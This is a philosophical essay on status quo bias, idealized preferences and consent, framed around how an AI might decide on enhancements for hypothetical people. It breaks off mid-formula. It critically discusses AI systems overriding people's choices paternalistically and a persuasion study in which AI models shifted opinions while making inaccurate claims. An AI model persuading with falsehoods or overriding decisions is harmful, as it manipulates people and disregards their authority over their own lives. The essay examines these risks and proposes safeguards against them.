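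Psychologists have plenty of evidence that people favour what they already have. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes an experiment that gave students either a mug or a large chocolate bar at random and then let them swap. About half should have wanted to swap, but roughly 90% kept their first gift. In a Californian study, electricity customers chose between six combinations of price and reliability. One group already had a reliable supply, and the other had a cheaper, less reliable one. About 60% of the first group and 58% of the second preferred the service they had, and only 6% of each group wanted the other's.

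These results don't show that everyone who likes the status quo is making a mistake. The students may simply have grown fond of their mugs, and Bostrom and Ord accept that such fondness need not be irrational. They use the term "status quo bias" only for an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the status quo, and they propose a test for it.

### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord imagine a safe and affordable way to raise human intelligence, and address people who think its overall consequences would be bad. The test has three steps:

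1. If someone thinks that raising a trait would be bad, ask whether lowering it would be good.
2. If she thinks that lowering it would be bad too, ask why the present level should be better than the levels on either side of it.
3. If she can give no good reason, suspect status quo bias.

The argument behind the test is that a trait such as intelligence can take many values, and only a few of them can be peaks, where a small change in either direction makes things worse. It would be surprising if humanity's current level happened to be one of them.

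Sometimes there is a good reason to prefer the status quo. Evolution has probably settled on a sensible ratio of heart size to body size, because animals with a bad one would have died. The burden of changing can also outweigh the benefit, which may be why the United States has not gone metric. The possible losses may be much larger than the possible gains, or a radical change might replace a person with somebody else instead of benefiting her. Bostrom and Ord think none of these reasons defeats the case for modestly enhancing intelligence. They do think transition costs could justify leaving everyone's height alone, since making people four inches taller would mean altering clothes, buildings and vehicles for no obvious benefit.

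In *Wisdom of the Established Pattern*, Janhonen objects to cancelling out status quo bias at all, because inclinations this deep probably have some lasting adaptive value. Bostrom and Ord reasonably answer that evolution selected for reproduction in surroundings very unlike modern ones, so an inclination that was useful then, such as a craving for sugar, may not be useful now.

### The poisoned water

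A second version, the double reversal test, deals with the objection that any change is costly or risky. Bostrom and Ord imagine that a chemical gets into the water supply and causes mild brain damage. Nobody can remove it, but scientists have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence just enough to offset the loss. Most people would think it right to use the therapy.

Many years later the chemical is about to disappear. As people's brains recover, the therapy will leave them more intelligent than before the accident. They could prevent this by pouring more of the poison into the water, but that would be absurd. Yet if they do nothing, they will be as intelligent as if they had used the therapy without ever being poisoned. Bostrom and Ord conclude that anyone who would accept the therapy and refuse the poison has a strong reason to think enhancement would be good even without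 an accident.

The example separates two meanings of "the status quo". One is the present level of a trait, which the therapy protects. The other is whatever happens if nobody intervenes, which people choose when they leave the water alone. The two usually coincide, so it is hard to tell which one someone is attached to.

### What the tests show about Ruth

Failing the test is evidence of bias, but not proof. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, restates the test to cover preferences as well as judgements about consequences, and stresses that it is fallible. Someone may fail it despite having a good reason that she cannot put into words, and an AI that treated every failure as an error would penalise her for being inarticulate.

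Ruth also doesn't have to claim that the present human lifespan is the best possible. Bostrom and Ord criticise the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised the US government, for worrying about longer lives without either wanting shorter ones or explaining why not. Ruth can say that youth, prime and decline need somewhere between 70 and 100 years. Present lifespans fall within that wide range, so there is no coincidence to explain. She should still be able to say why the range ends where it does. Most people in history lived well under 40 years. If she would have defended a lifespan of 40 just as firmly in a century when people died at that age, her belief probably comes more from what she is used to than from any idea that a life has an arc.

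Suppose that pollution threatened to shorten Ruth's life by ten years, and that she took a drug to slow her ageing enough to offset this. When the pollution cleared, Bostrom and Ord would ask whether she should take up heavy smoking to return to her old life expectancy, and of course she wouldn't. But if the drug worked only while she took it, she could stop, as they suggest people might stop taking growth hormone once a threat to their height had passed. If the effect was permanent, her willingness to live with it would show that the arc of her life can stretch by ten years. Age reversal is a different change because it would remove the decline altogether.

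Bostrom and Ord admit in a footnote that the test is less conclusive for very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely than a narrow one to contain a peak. Ruth could agree that a slightly better memory would be good for her and still think that a far more powerful mind would not be, without giving us reason to suspect bias.

It is harder for her to resist a modest implant on these grounds. She would not want to reason slightly worse, so under the test she has to explain why her present ability is best. She might concede that it isn't and say she wants to keep it because it is hers.

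### Valuing things because they already exist

The philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) developed that kind of answer into a theory in *Rescuing conservatism*, which defends a bias towards keeping what is valuable even when something more valuable could replace it. He thinks people can value a thing as the particular valuable thing it is, and also because of its special relation to them.

Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, illustrate the first kind of value with Michelangelo's David. Suppose Michelangelo could have made a finer statue, of Eve, but only by destroying David to reuse its rare material. On Cohen's view, he should have left David alone. For the second kind, they imagine a family with an arthritic old dog called Jessie. A friend offers the family Sally, a puppy who would be a better pet in every way, but they would fail to value Jessie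 if they put her down to make room for Sally.

Cohen applied the idea to enhancement. Pugh and colleagues quote his description of a man who gradually replaces his defective flesh, including parts of his brain, with perfect artificial substitutes. Cohen called this "surely a ghastly scenario". He also would not have wanted to remove every human fault, because he thought some, perhaps including envy, are part of the package that people cherish.

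Nebel uses Cohen's principle to answer the reversal test. Either raising or lowering human intelligence might destroy something valuable that exists now, such as a way of life. A person can therefore oppose both changes without believing that the present level is optimal. Nebel calls this only a partial rescue, since the benefits of a change may outweigh the loss.

He also defends preferences that depend on a person's current situation. To be a great basketball player, he would need more athletic ambition and less love of philosophy. He sees no reason to judge which life is better for him from a viewpoint that ignores what he loves now. The same reasoning supports Ruth when she judges the implant by the friendships and work she already has. It would also support an enhanced Omar who judged an ordinary life by the projects he had taken up since his enhancement.

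Critics have found weaknesses in Cohen's version. Bader (2013), reviewing *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the book that contains Cohen's essay, points out that the replacement will also exist once someone has made it. Suppose that Ruth's present mind is worth 100 on some scale, and that the fact that it already exists adds 20. An enhanced mind worth 110 is not good enough to replace it, but one worth 130 is. If somebody installs the mind worth 110 anyway, it gains a similar bonus, and the principle now counts against removing it. Bader objects that the principle would require a person to dread the change beforehand and be glad of it, or at least not mind it, afterwards.

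This result is partly welcome to a designer, because the principle would protect Omar's enhanced mind as firmly as Ruth's ordinary one. But the principle would also justify a forced enhancement once it had been carried out, so it cannot protect Ruth from an AI that enhances her without waiting for her consent.

Cohen's principle does not always favour refusal either. Pugh and colleagues argue that life extension can preserve valuable things that ageing destroys, such as memory, hearing and the person herself. Danaher (2016), in *An evaluative conservative case for biomedical enhancement*, goes further, arguing that conservatives of Cohen's kind have strong reasons to prioritise biomedical enhancement. Cohen's principle therefore gives Ruth a stronger case against the implant than against age reversal. She can reply that she cherishes a life with a particular shape, and that a life without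 an ending does not preserve it, any more than repeating the last chorus forever preserves a song. This is reasonable, but it relies on her belief in a natural arc rather than on Cohen's principle.

Personal value is the most useful part of the theory for a neutral procedure because it gives Ruth a reason that it does not give Omar, who is not attached to his present abilities. Cohen also seems to have thought that people have a shared reason to preserve human beings as they are. *Bioconservatism, partiality, and the human nature objection to enhancement* strengthens that idea by adding a reasonable partiality for humanity. If a designer made this partiality an idealizing condition, it would count against Omar's acceptance even if he did not feel it, so she should let people have conservative reasons without requiring them.

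### Running the test on Omar

Omar can't fail the reversal test as Bostrom and Ord state it, because the test begins with someone who thinks an increase would be bad, and he thinks it would be good. A person who wanted everybody to live much shorter lives would also pass, because she too wants a change in one direction. Bostrom and Ord say much the same about the philosopher Michael Sandel, who may pass because he seems to want parents to have less influence over their children's traits than they do now. The test therefore challenges moderate refusers more than extreme ones, and doesn't challenge enthusiasts at all.

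Bostrom and Ord mention that opponents of enhancement could accuse its supporters of a bias in favour of the new, but their test has no step to detect one. This is a serious fault if a procedure uses the test alone. A designer who wants to treat both sides equally has to add such a step.

The argument from coincidence applies to enhancement as well as to the status quo. If the present level of a trait is unlikely to be the best one, it is also unlikely, without further evidence, that every higher level is better than the one below, since that would be an equally special case. The AI could ask Omar whether there is any length of life or degree of intelligence beyond which more would stop being good for him. If he says there is none, he owes a reason, just as Ruth does.

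Bostrom offers something like a reason in his essay on transhumanist values. He wonders what Beethoven and Goethe might have become if they were still alive. They might be "rigid old grumps" who talk only about the achievements of their youth, or they might have kept growing and reached a maturity nobody can now imagine. He concludes there is a serious possibility of something precious there. That is a good argument for finding out, but it doesn't show that growth has no limit. Omar could fall back on saying that he would like the next hundred years and will decide about the rest then. He would still have a good reason to accept, just as Ruth could still refuse if her arc became a range.

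Nebel describes a sign of status quo bias that works better in both directions. He asks whether someone would still prefer an outcome if she learned that it was not the status quo. Ruth could imagine a world in which everyone already lives to 300 and a new treatment restores the old pattern of ageing. If she would want that treatment, her preference is for the pattern itself. Omar could imagine that he has always had a powerful mind and that an ordinary one would be new. If the ordinary one would then tempt him, he may mostly like new things.

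Neither answer would justify overturning a decision, because on Cohen's view and Nebel's it can be reasonable for preferences to depend on what already exists. The AI can ask Ruth and Omar the questions and let them decide what to make of their answers. But it can correct a factual mistake behind the attachment. Bostrom and Ord cite evidence that people overestimate how long their emotional reactions to future events will last. Ruth may overestimate how long she would feel strange with an implant, and Omar may overestimate how long his delight would last.

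### Looking for a rational agent inside the person

Economists faced a similar problem before AI designers did. Experiments showed that people's choices vary with details that shouldn't matter, such as which option is described first. Many economists still wanted to measure welfare by people's preferences, so they treated these inconsistencies as errors and tried to work out what each person would have chosen without them.

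Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticise this method in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016). They argue that it treats a human being as a rational agent with stable and consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts those preferences. The economist's job is then to remove the shell. They object that psychology gives no reason to believe in such an agent. In a well-known example, cafeteria customers are more likely to take whichever food they see first. A customer with perfect information, attention and self-control might still feel more like cake when the cake was at the front, without making any error of reasoning. There may be no fact about whether he "really" prefers cake or fruit.

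This criticism applies to a designer who wants to remove Ruth's attachment to the status quo. The designer assumes that Ruth has underlying preferences that do not depend on the life she has led. She may have none, in which case the procedure has created new preferences and the designer has wrongly attributed them to her. An AI that removed Omar's excitement about new things to find his underlying preferences would make the same assumption about him.

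Nebel reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. In some experiments, people favour the status quo even though they seem to know as much about the alternatives, so giving them more facts might not change their minds. A designer could remove the preference by adding "free from status quo bias" to the idealizing conditions, or by making the extrapolated person forget which option is the status quo. Nebel replies that either change assumes the preference is irrational, which is the point in dispute.

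The criticism has limits. Fred wants a diamond and would himself call his guess about box A an error, so calling it one doesn't require a theory of an inner agent. Yudkowsky also doesn't assume that every person has a hidden answer. He expects some extrapolations to be unpredictable and others to contradict themselves, and says that when this happens too much, the AI "does not guess". It leaves the problem pending and either calls a programmer, suspends itself or shuts down in a controlled way. That is sensible for a machine, but Ruth and Omar go on living while the problem is pending, so the procedure needs a default for them.

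### Comparing three defaults

A designer could set the default to each person's actual choice, to no enhancement for anybody, or to whichever option is easiest to undo. The table applies these defaults to Ruth, Omar and Nadia, assuming Nadia is undecided about both age reversal and the implant.

| Default | Implant | Age reversal |
|---|---|---|
| The person's actual choice | Omar has it, Ruth does not, and Nadia's case stays open | Omar has it, Ruth does not, and Nadia's case stays open |
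| The unenhanced state | Nobody has it | Nobody has it, and all three grow old |
| The most reversible option | Probably nobody has it, because the AI can offer it again | Possibly everybody has it, because people can stop treatment but cannot come back from the dead |

Making the unenhanced state the default gives Ruth what she asked for and denies Omar what he asked for, even though it looks cautious. When the procedure hasn't shown that either of them is mistaken, there is no reason to side with one. The term "unenhanced state" is also ambiguous, as the poisoned water example shows. If Ruth is 70 and literally wants to stay as she is, she needs age reversal, because letting nature take its course will change her a great deal.

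Following the actual choice treats the two of them alike. Blackford (2021) gives this default some further support in *Destiny and Desire*. He observes that radically enhanced people would judge their decision by standards the enhancement had altered, and he finds it plausible that people can only choose by the values they hold now. The weakness of this default is that actual choices can depend on how somebody presents the options, as in the cafeteria. The AI should therefore describe the options neutrally, with the correct figures, and avoid presenting either one as the normal choice.

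Nadia, however, hasn't made a choice for the designer to follow. For her, the designer might well prefer the option that is easiest to reverse. Yudkowsky similarly wants his procedure to leave options open where humanity's future course is unpredictable.

### When waiting cannot be undone

People often assume that refusing is the reversible choice, and for the implant this is mostly true. If Nadia goes without it this year, the AI can offer it again next year and she will have lost only a year's use. If she has it, a surgeon may be able to take it out, but by then her brain may have adapted to it and her tastes may have changed, so that she no longer wants it removed. Because of his point about altered standards, Blackford sees some reason for even people who sympathise with radical enhancement to take it in small steps.

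Age reversal is different because people die while they wait. Suppose that Nadia's risk of dying is 2% a year. Her chance of surviving 20 years is 0.98^20, or about 67%, so she has about a 33% chance of dying during the wait. Even a five-year delay carries a risk of nearly 10%.

The true figure would be worse, since an adult's risk of death roughly doubles every eight years. If Nadia's annual risk started at 2% and rose at that rate, she would have about a 65% chance of dying within 20 years. Age reversal would not protect her from every accident or infection, but it would remove most of the increase in risk. The AI's promise to repeat the offer in 20 years is therefore of little use to her, because she would probably be dead by then.

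So for an undecided person, a default that keeps options open favours age reversal but not the implant. With Nadia's agreement, the AI might give her age reversal for a year at a time while she decides. She could stop at any point and grow old from there.

The same rule would be unfair if the AI applied it to Ruth. She has already decided, and her decision includes dying at the end of a natural life. She considers the treatment irreversible, because stopping it at 120 would not give her back a life in which youth, prime and decline came at their natural times. Whether an option counts as reversible depends on which losses the designer counts, and a designer who counts only lost years has adopted Omar's list of losses. Reversibility is therefore a poor reason to overrule people who have decided, though it is a good way to choose for those who have not.

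### Making "no" easier than "yes"

Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal contains a different kind of default, in which it should take less agreement among extrapolated people to stop something than to make it happen. A warning from a very different self should therefore carry more weight than a recommendation. Suppose there is an 80% chance that humanity's unimaginably distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for no reason that anyone alive can understand. That may be a poor reason to make people fill their lives with cheesecake now, but it is probably a good reason to stop them destroying the cheesecakes they have.

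Later in the same paper he took the rule out of the initial dynamic, the procedure that the programmers would write. He had come to think that he was confusing the question of how to find out what humanity wants with the question of what sort of world would be pleasant to live in, and that the rule belonged to the second. The rule also created inertia. If changing the system takes more agreement than blocking a change, the programmers' first attempt may survive because too few people agree on a replacement. He added that the rule might come back if it could avoid this effect.

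His worry about inertia applies to enhancement as well. Suppose an AI must be 90% sure before it acts on an extrapolated "yes" to a treatment, but only 60% sure before it acts on an extrapolated "no". Ruth refuses an implant and Omar accepts one. The AI is 75% sure that an extrapolated Ruth would accept and 75% sure that an extrapolated Omar would decline. It therefore upholds Ruth's refusal but overrides Omar's acceptance, although the evidence against each decision is equally strong. If everyone already had implants and the treatment was to remove them, the same thresholds would favour keeping them. The rule favours whatever state already exists, which at present is the unenhanced one.

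The effect would be worse if the AI pooled everyone's wishes. Yudkowsky suggests that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might cancel a weak, muddled one held by 60%. A determined minority could then prevent Omar from reversing his age, rather than only refusing the treatment for themselves.

A designer can keep what is attractive about the rule by having "no" mean an objection to overturning a person's own decision, whichever way she decided. With a threshold of 90% for every reversal, Ruth's refusal and Omar's acceptance would both stand. Operating on an unwilling woman is probably much worse than withholding an operation from a willing man. That is a reason for the AI to require even more certainty before treating Ruth against her will, but not to require less before turning Omar away, particularly when the treatment keeps him alive.

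## Tying the result to what the actual person endorses

An AI will sometimes reach the threshold for overturning a decision, however high the designer sets it. Suppose an AI is 95% sure that an extrapolated Ruth would choose the implant. It tells the actual Ruth, and she still says no. The designer could adopt an endorsement requirement, under which such a result counts only if Ruth accepts it, or at least accepts the procedure that produced it.

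### A good that leaves her cold

One argument for the requirement comes from theories of what is good for people. Railton thought that something could be good for a person only if it could appeal to him. Hawkins (2019), in *Internalism and Prudential Value*, quotes Railton's warning against "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". But Railton requires only that the thing would appeal to the person if he were rational and aware. A result that doesn't appeal to the actual Ruth at all can therefore meet his condition, as long as it appeals to Ruth-Plus.

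Connie Rosati asks for more in *Internalism and the Good for a Person* (1996). Her requirement has two levels, and something can be good for Ruth only if it meets both:

1. Under certain improved conditions, Ruth would want it for her actual self, while thinking of herself as about to take that self's place.
2. In ordinary good conditions for judgement, the actual Ruth cares what she would want under those improved conditions.

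Hawkins explains that ordinary good conditions exclude being asleep, drunk, delusional, clinically depressed or in the grip of intense emotion. Ruth has to care about the opinion of the self who sees why an implant would be good for her, even if she doesn't see why herself. She probably cares what she would want if she knew the true complication rate. If she doesn't care what she would want with ten times as many neurons, a verdict reached with those neurons fails the requirement. Omar can likewise dismiss the verdict of an extrapolated self whose opinion he doesn't care about.

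Tying the result to what the actual person endorses gives each person some control over the idealizing conditions. This suits a designer who wants to favour neither side, but it also gives control to people who would use it badly. A man who sincerely didn't care what he would want if he knew his glass contained petrol could dismiss the advice not to drink it. Though few people would be that indifferent about petrol, some may be when deciding whether to have surgery.

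Hawkins rejects Rosati's requirement for a different reason. She agrees that a person must respond positively in some way to a good she already has. In her example, writing is not good in itself for Samia, a newspaper writer who finds it draining, takes no pleasure in it and sees no value in it. But a person may have to change greatly before she can have some other good. Hawkins imagines Martha, an artist with recurrent depression. A drug would end the depression and slightly alter her personality. She would make worse art, but she would have healthy relationships and succeed at other things, and Hawkins supposes that this life would be better for her. Martha might know all this and still not feel drawn to that life, particularly if she can't identify with the woman she would become. Hawkins thinks the drug could still be her best choice.

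Ruth resembles Martha. If Hawkins is right, Ruth's coldness toward the implant doesn't show that it would be bad for her. Nor does Omar's eagerness show that it would be good for him, since his best life might begin with giving up his ambitions, which wouldn't appeal to him either. But Hawkins is asking what would be good for Martha, and the answer doesn't settle whether anyone may slip the drug into her coffee. A designer can accept Hawkins's objection and still require endorsement, as long as she bases the requirement on Ruth's authority over her own life. Patten conceded that his standard of neutrality might need a separate principle against paternalism, and this requirement could serve as one.

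Ronald Dworkin's version allows less room for goods that a person can't yet appreciate. As Andrew Franklin-Hall explains in the Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy (2024), Dworkin holds that nothing improves a life, except as a means to something else, unless the person endorses its value at some level. Dworkin writes that value "cannot be poured into a life from the outside". For Dworkin, the thing endorsed must also be worth having. A designer who accepts the thesis must still decide when the endorsement has to come.

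### When she has to agree

Ruth could give her approval at four points, and the choice of point has a large effect on which decisions survive.

| Requirement | Ruth's refusal | Omar's acceptance | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of the procedure beforehand | Stands, because she rejects any procedure that could overrule her | Stands, for the same reason | Whatever the person has already decided |
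| Approval of each step | Stands unless she agrees to every step towards acceptance | Stands unless he agrees to every step towards refusal | Depends on the number of steps and on who approves them |
| Acceptance of the result once explained | Stands unless the explanation convinces her | Stands unless the explanation convinces him | The side whose case is easier to explain |
| Approval afterwards | Falls if the enhanced Ruth is glad | Falls if the unenhanced Omar is content | Whatever the AI does |

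Approval beforehand protects mistakes as effectively as it protects present commitments, so Ruth would go on overestimating the risk. The designer can reduce this problem by seeking approval for parts of the procedure separately. Ruth might let the AI check her figures but not examine her belief in a natural arc, and Omar should have the same choice about his belief in limitless growth.

People who approve an idealization procedure beforehand don't know what result it will give. Omar might approve it because he expects his idealized self to agree with him. Hospitals let patients withdraw consent up to the start of an operation, and an AI should likewise let people withdraw their approval until it acts on the result. Otherwise, approval Ruth gave at 30 could commit her to brain surgery at 60, and approval Omar gave could deny him a treatment he still wants.

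Approval of each step soon stops being approval by the actual person, though it seems gentler. Ruth agrees to an afternoon's reading, then to a month of discussion, then to a small memory aid, and each slightly altered Ruth approves the next change. The thirtieth Ruth may be someone the first would never have entrusted with her life, although none of them objected along the way.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do this to her too. She might call the change brainwashing now, but she would call it an insight after reading the book, and she can't tell which it is just by predicting it accurately. She should be able to refuse to read it. An AI that idealizes someone's values in steps should therefore tell them where the steps probably lead, and the person as they were before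 the first step should keep the veto.

The number of steps also matters. If Ruth has a 5% chance of objecting at each of 20 steps, and the chances are independent, she will finish without objecting only about 36% of the time. But if the AI responds to every "no" by asking again, and each request has a 5% chance of getting a "yes", then 20 requests will produce at least one "yes" about 64% of the time. As with time to think, the designer has to fix the number of steps and the number of requests in advance and use the same ones for Omar.

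Acceptance after an explanation is closest to how people treat their friends. Ruth and Omar would each hear the true figures and keep to their decisions. A man who wanted the implant only because he overestimated its benefit would change his mind, and the AI would not have to overrule anybody. But the rule tends to favour Omar's side, because the benefits of an implant are easier to put into numbers than the worth of a natural ending.

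Approval afterwards is the weakest of the four, because people can come to approve of whichever life they are given. Ruth may be delighted with the implant if the AI gives it to her against her will, and just as delighted with her ordinary mind if the AI leaves her alone. Omar, denied the implant, might take up gardening and within a few years be glad about how things turned out. The AI could justify any of these outcomes by citing the person's later approval.

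Dworkin saw part of this problem. He held that a change doesn't improve someone's life if the means used to win her endorsement made her less able to reflect on the change's merits. That rules out an implant that simply makes people like implants, but not one that makes them better at reflecting, which is the kind Ruth is refusing.

Franklin-Hall proposes a stricter filter for a different problem, the way dementia changes a person's values. Mr Amato once thought privacy and propriety were essential to living with dignity. He now has Alzheimer's disease and is fairly content in a care home, where he walks around half-dressed. Franklin-Hall argues that if a man can no longer understand what he valued and why, he has lost his old values without revising them, so they can still bear on what is good for him.

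This filter would protect Omar if old age damaged his mind and he stopped caring about growth. His contentment would not show that forgoing treatment had been right for him. It would also protect Ruth from an implant that left her unable to grasp what the natural arc had meant to her. But if the enhanced Ruth remembered her old belief perfectly and thought it silly, she would have revised it, and her approval would count. A designer would do better to use later regret as a reason to stop or reverse a treatment, without ever taking later approval as permission to impose one.

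### Choosing among ideal selves

Even if Ruth agrees to consult an extrapolated self, she still has to decide which one. Horne points out that idealization can remove a desire that rests on a mistake, but it can also supply reasons for things a person has never considered. His example is someone who has never heard of kiwi fruit but would love it. Correcting Ruth's estimate of the risk removes a mistake, but telling her that she would love a mind she has never had is more like telling that person about kiwi fruit. There are many things Ruth has never considered but would love, so her desires could develop into those of many rival ideal selves, as the environmentalist Greenie's could.

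Horne rejects the option of choosing the ideal self who most resembles the actual person, which would usually leave both Ruth's and Omar's decisions unchanged. He doubts there is one right way to measure resemblance, which could depend on how many values are preserved, how strong they are or how long the person has held them. He also thinks every ideal self is equally the person with her errors removed, so resembling the unreliable original gives none of them extra authority.

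He then considers letting the ideal selves vote. Each would rank the options, giving *n* − 1 points to the best of *n*, *n* − 2 to the next and so on. He is fairly confident that some method like this could produce a winner, and the winner might well be a moderate option. But the actual person could hardly ever work out the result. Even if she learned it, she might not feel motivated by it, since the selves who backed it may have had incompatible reasons. This brings back Railton's worry that a person's supposed good could fail to engage her.

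Horne's own solution models the ideal self on a trustee. Ruth should follow the ideal self she would choose if she could see all her possible ideal selves. Like a trustee, that self may go against her present preferences but must serve her interests. Ruth is completely free to choose whom to trust.

The obvious objection is that this restores the ignorance that idealization aims to remove, since Ruth would be choosing with her present fears and understanding. Horne asks why anyone should give "this unimpressive specimen" the final say. He answers that she chooses only among idealized candidates, who all know the facts and have consistent aims, so none of them will tell her to drink petrol. She can't choose wrongly through ignorance of the facts, because all the options are equally rational. He also denies that people would always choose the most familiar candidate. Greenie might look at the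 eco-terrorist she could become and feel that this was what she had been searching for. That point is fair, though someone choosing to become an eco-terrorist is not a reassuring example.

Horne's solution suits Ruth and Omar rather well. Ruth's ideal selves surely include one who knows the true complication rate and still believes in a natural arc, because no fact refutes that belief. Omar's include one who knows his true chance of benefit and still wants the implant. Each can trust that self, so both decisions stand. But the choice Horne describes is hypothetical, so an AI would have to estimate whom Ruth would trust if she could see every candidate, and she objects to the use of such estimates in place of her own view. She also can't answer "none of them". Horne allows that a few people might find all their ideal selves remote and unappealing, but he thinks even they are better off with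 a choice than without one.

Carlsmith would let her answer "none of them". He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate machinery made of tiny mirrors. This self warns that it would be a terrible mistake to create a world of happy puppies instead. Carlsmith can see the appeal of the puppies but not of the mirrors. The imagined self may have seen something precious, or may have turned into an alien with some of Carlsmith's memories, and Carlsmith doubts that any fact settles which.

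Carlsmith also argues that deferring to hypothetical selves has to stop somewhere. Suppose a woman believes she should do whatever she would do if she had full information, and then she gets it. Her principle now tells her to do whatever she would do in the position she is already in. She has no wiser self to consult, so she has to make a choice that isn't an attempt to copy someone else's. Carlsmith thinks such choices come up all along the way, and that people partly create themselves by making them. A friend of his was distressed to think that his idealized self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith's answer is that the friend can simply reject that self.

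Carlsmith keeps most of what made idealization attractive. On his view, a man who takes his robot to the park, believing it to be a conscious puppy, is still making a mistake by his own standards. Hypothetical selves can't bind the actual person, but they can still advise her, and if nearly all of them warn against something, she has good reason to listen. Carlsmith admits that he hasn't fully worked out how this kind of choice differs from an arbitrary one, and that is the weakest part of his case. A defender of extrapolation could fairly ask why a choice made without a standard deserves so much respect.

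The disagreement matters to Ruth because it means she can object to being spoken for without doubting the AI's accuracy. Even if the AI perfectly predicted what another version of her would want, she would still have to make her own decision. Omar can make the same objection when an AI predicts that he would tire of growth.

### Limits on how far to go

An AI can also respect the actual person by not extrapolating very far from her. Yudkowsky measures this distance by how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as she is now. At a short distance, she would readily agree once she heard the explanation. At a medium distance, the wish would seem obvious to her, but only after long education and argument. At a long distance, she would find it incomprehensible.

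A Ruth who estimated the risk correctly would be a short distance from the actual person. A Ruth who had given up the natural arc after years of argument would be a medium distance away, and so would an Omar who had come to think growth should end. A Ruth whose new mind cared about things that have no name yet would be a long distance away.

Yudkowsky would let ordinary people extrapolate a friend's wishes only a short distance. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friend should accept his decision, because people extrapolate badly and are too fond of interfering with others "for their own good". Yudkowsky makes an exception for parents and children. He doesn't extend the rule to very powerful machines, which he compares to genies. In his view, a genie that warned Fred that his wish was dangerous, then granted it on his angry orders, would not be helping him.

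That argument is about granting dangerous wishes, so it mainly gives an AI a reason to turn Omar down, since Ruth isn't asking for anything. If a designer treated Ruth's refusal of age reversal as another dangerous wish because it will also kill her in the end, the exception would cover almost any decision about enhancement, and the person's agreement would protect very little. It seems safer to keep the exception for cases like Fred's, because he doesn't understand what he is asking for, while Ruth understands that she will die.

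The political philosopher Gerald Gaus set a limit partway along Yudkowsky's scale. In *The Order of Public Reason* (2011), he argues that a moral rule has authority over people only if each of them has sufficient reason to accept it. He counts the reasons that someone could reach with a respectable amount of good reasoning, starting from her own beliefs and values. Counting only what people already think would let anyone escape a rule by refusing to think about it, while counting everything a perfect reasoner would conclude would give people reasons they could never discover.

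Unlike Yudkowsky's short distance, this limit doesn't depend on whether the person would agree. Ruth has a reason to revise her figure if she could discover in an afternoon that it came from an out-of-date trial, even if she won't spend the afternoon, but she has no reason now to abandon the natural arc if it would take her thirty years of philosophy to do so. Gaus also lets people accept or reject a rule for reasons that others don't share, so Ruth doesn't have to persuade Omar that her belief is sound.

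A designer could combine the two limits. Gaus's would determine which considerations the AI may raise with Ruth, and her own agreement would determine which of them take effect. It is still unclear how much reasoning counts as respectable. Someone with an implant might do in an hour what takes Ruth a year, so the designer should measure the effort by the mind the person actually has. The distance between Ruth and a wish also shouldn't depend on what her neighbours find obvious. In a town where most people had implants, accepting one might look like common sense, and refusing might look like a position that needed years of argument.

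### When explanation becomes persuasion

Whether Ruth would agree with a result after hearing it explained depends partly on who explains it. A persuasive enough AI could explain almost any result in a way that led her to endorse it.

The best evidence from 2025 comes from three large experiments in Britain. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people talk to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with that position on a 100-point scale, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation.

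The average version of the AI moved opinions by 9.4 points. The researchers estimated that a version built to be as persuasive as possible would move them by 15.9 points, and by 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. Training a model to persuade raised its effect by up to 51%, and the most effective instructions raised it by up to 27%. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one point on average. Packing the conversation with information worked best, but about 30% of the factual claims in the most persuasive conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16% in an average one.

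Suppose Ruth's willingness to have an implant is 40 out of 100, and she would agree to it above 50. A shift of 9.4 points would leave her just short, at 49.4, and a shift of 15.9 would take her to 55.9. Her endorsement would then depend on how hard the AI had tried to persuade her. She would probably be harder to persuade than the study's participants, because having brain surgery is a much more serious decision than changing a rating of a government policy. But the participants talked for only a few minutes, to models that are now more than a year old, whereas an AI carrying out an extrapolation might talk to Ruth for weeks.

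Forbidding the AI to use personal details would be a weak safeguard, since tailoring hardly mattered in the results. Checking the AI's facts would help more, because the most persuasive versions were also the least accurate. But a long list of true facts that all point the same way can still mislead. To counter this, a second AI could argue the opposite case with equal time and access to the evidence, though this might still favor whichever side has more numbers to quote.

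The designer's most important safeguard is probably never to reward the AI during training for the number of people who accept its conclusions, because that would train it to persuade. An outsider could also check whether the designer followed this rule more easily than they could check the tone of a thousand conversations.

A waiting period would help too. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again a month after they talked to one of the models, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained. If the AI left Ruth alone for a month and then asked again, more than half of a similar effect would have worn off. For someone with a 2% annual risk of death, a month's delay adds about a 0.17% risk of dying, which is small even when the treatment is age reversal. Omar should get the same waiting period if the AI has talked him out of something.

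In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose building limits on influence into the AI itself. They treat a person's preferences as changing while she uses the system. The AI tries to improve her well-being, but only in ways that satisfy several constraints. One limits how far and how fast her preferences may diverge from what they would have been under a baseline, such as minimal intervention. Another forbids the AI from increasing the expected factual error in the beliefs that shape her preferences.

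The cap treats a correction and a manipulation alike if they move Ruth equally far. If she had refused only because of her mistaken figure, telling her the truth could use up the whole allowance. The designer could avoid this by setting the baseline at the view Ruth would hold after hearing the correct facts and then being left alone. Any movement beyond that would come from something other than the correction.

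### Approval at a chosen date

Kanwal and Tran also turn approval afterwards into a formal constraint. The AI may follow a course of action only if

D(τ; θ<sub>T</sub>) < ε

Here τ is the whole course of events, including what the AI did and how the person changed. θ<sub>T</sub> is her preferences at the end date T. D measures her dissatisfaction when she looks back from that date, which is high if she would have preferred some readily available alternative. ε is the most dissatisfaction the designer will tolerate.

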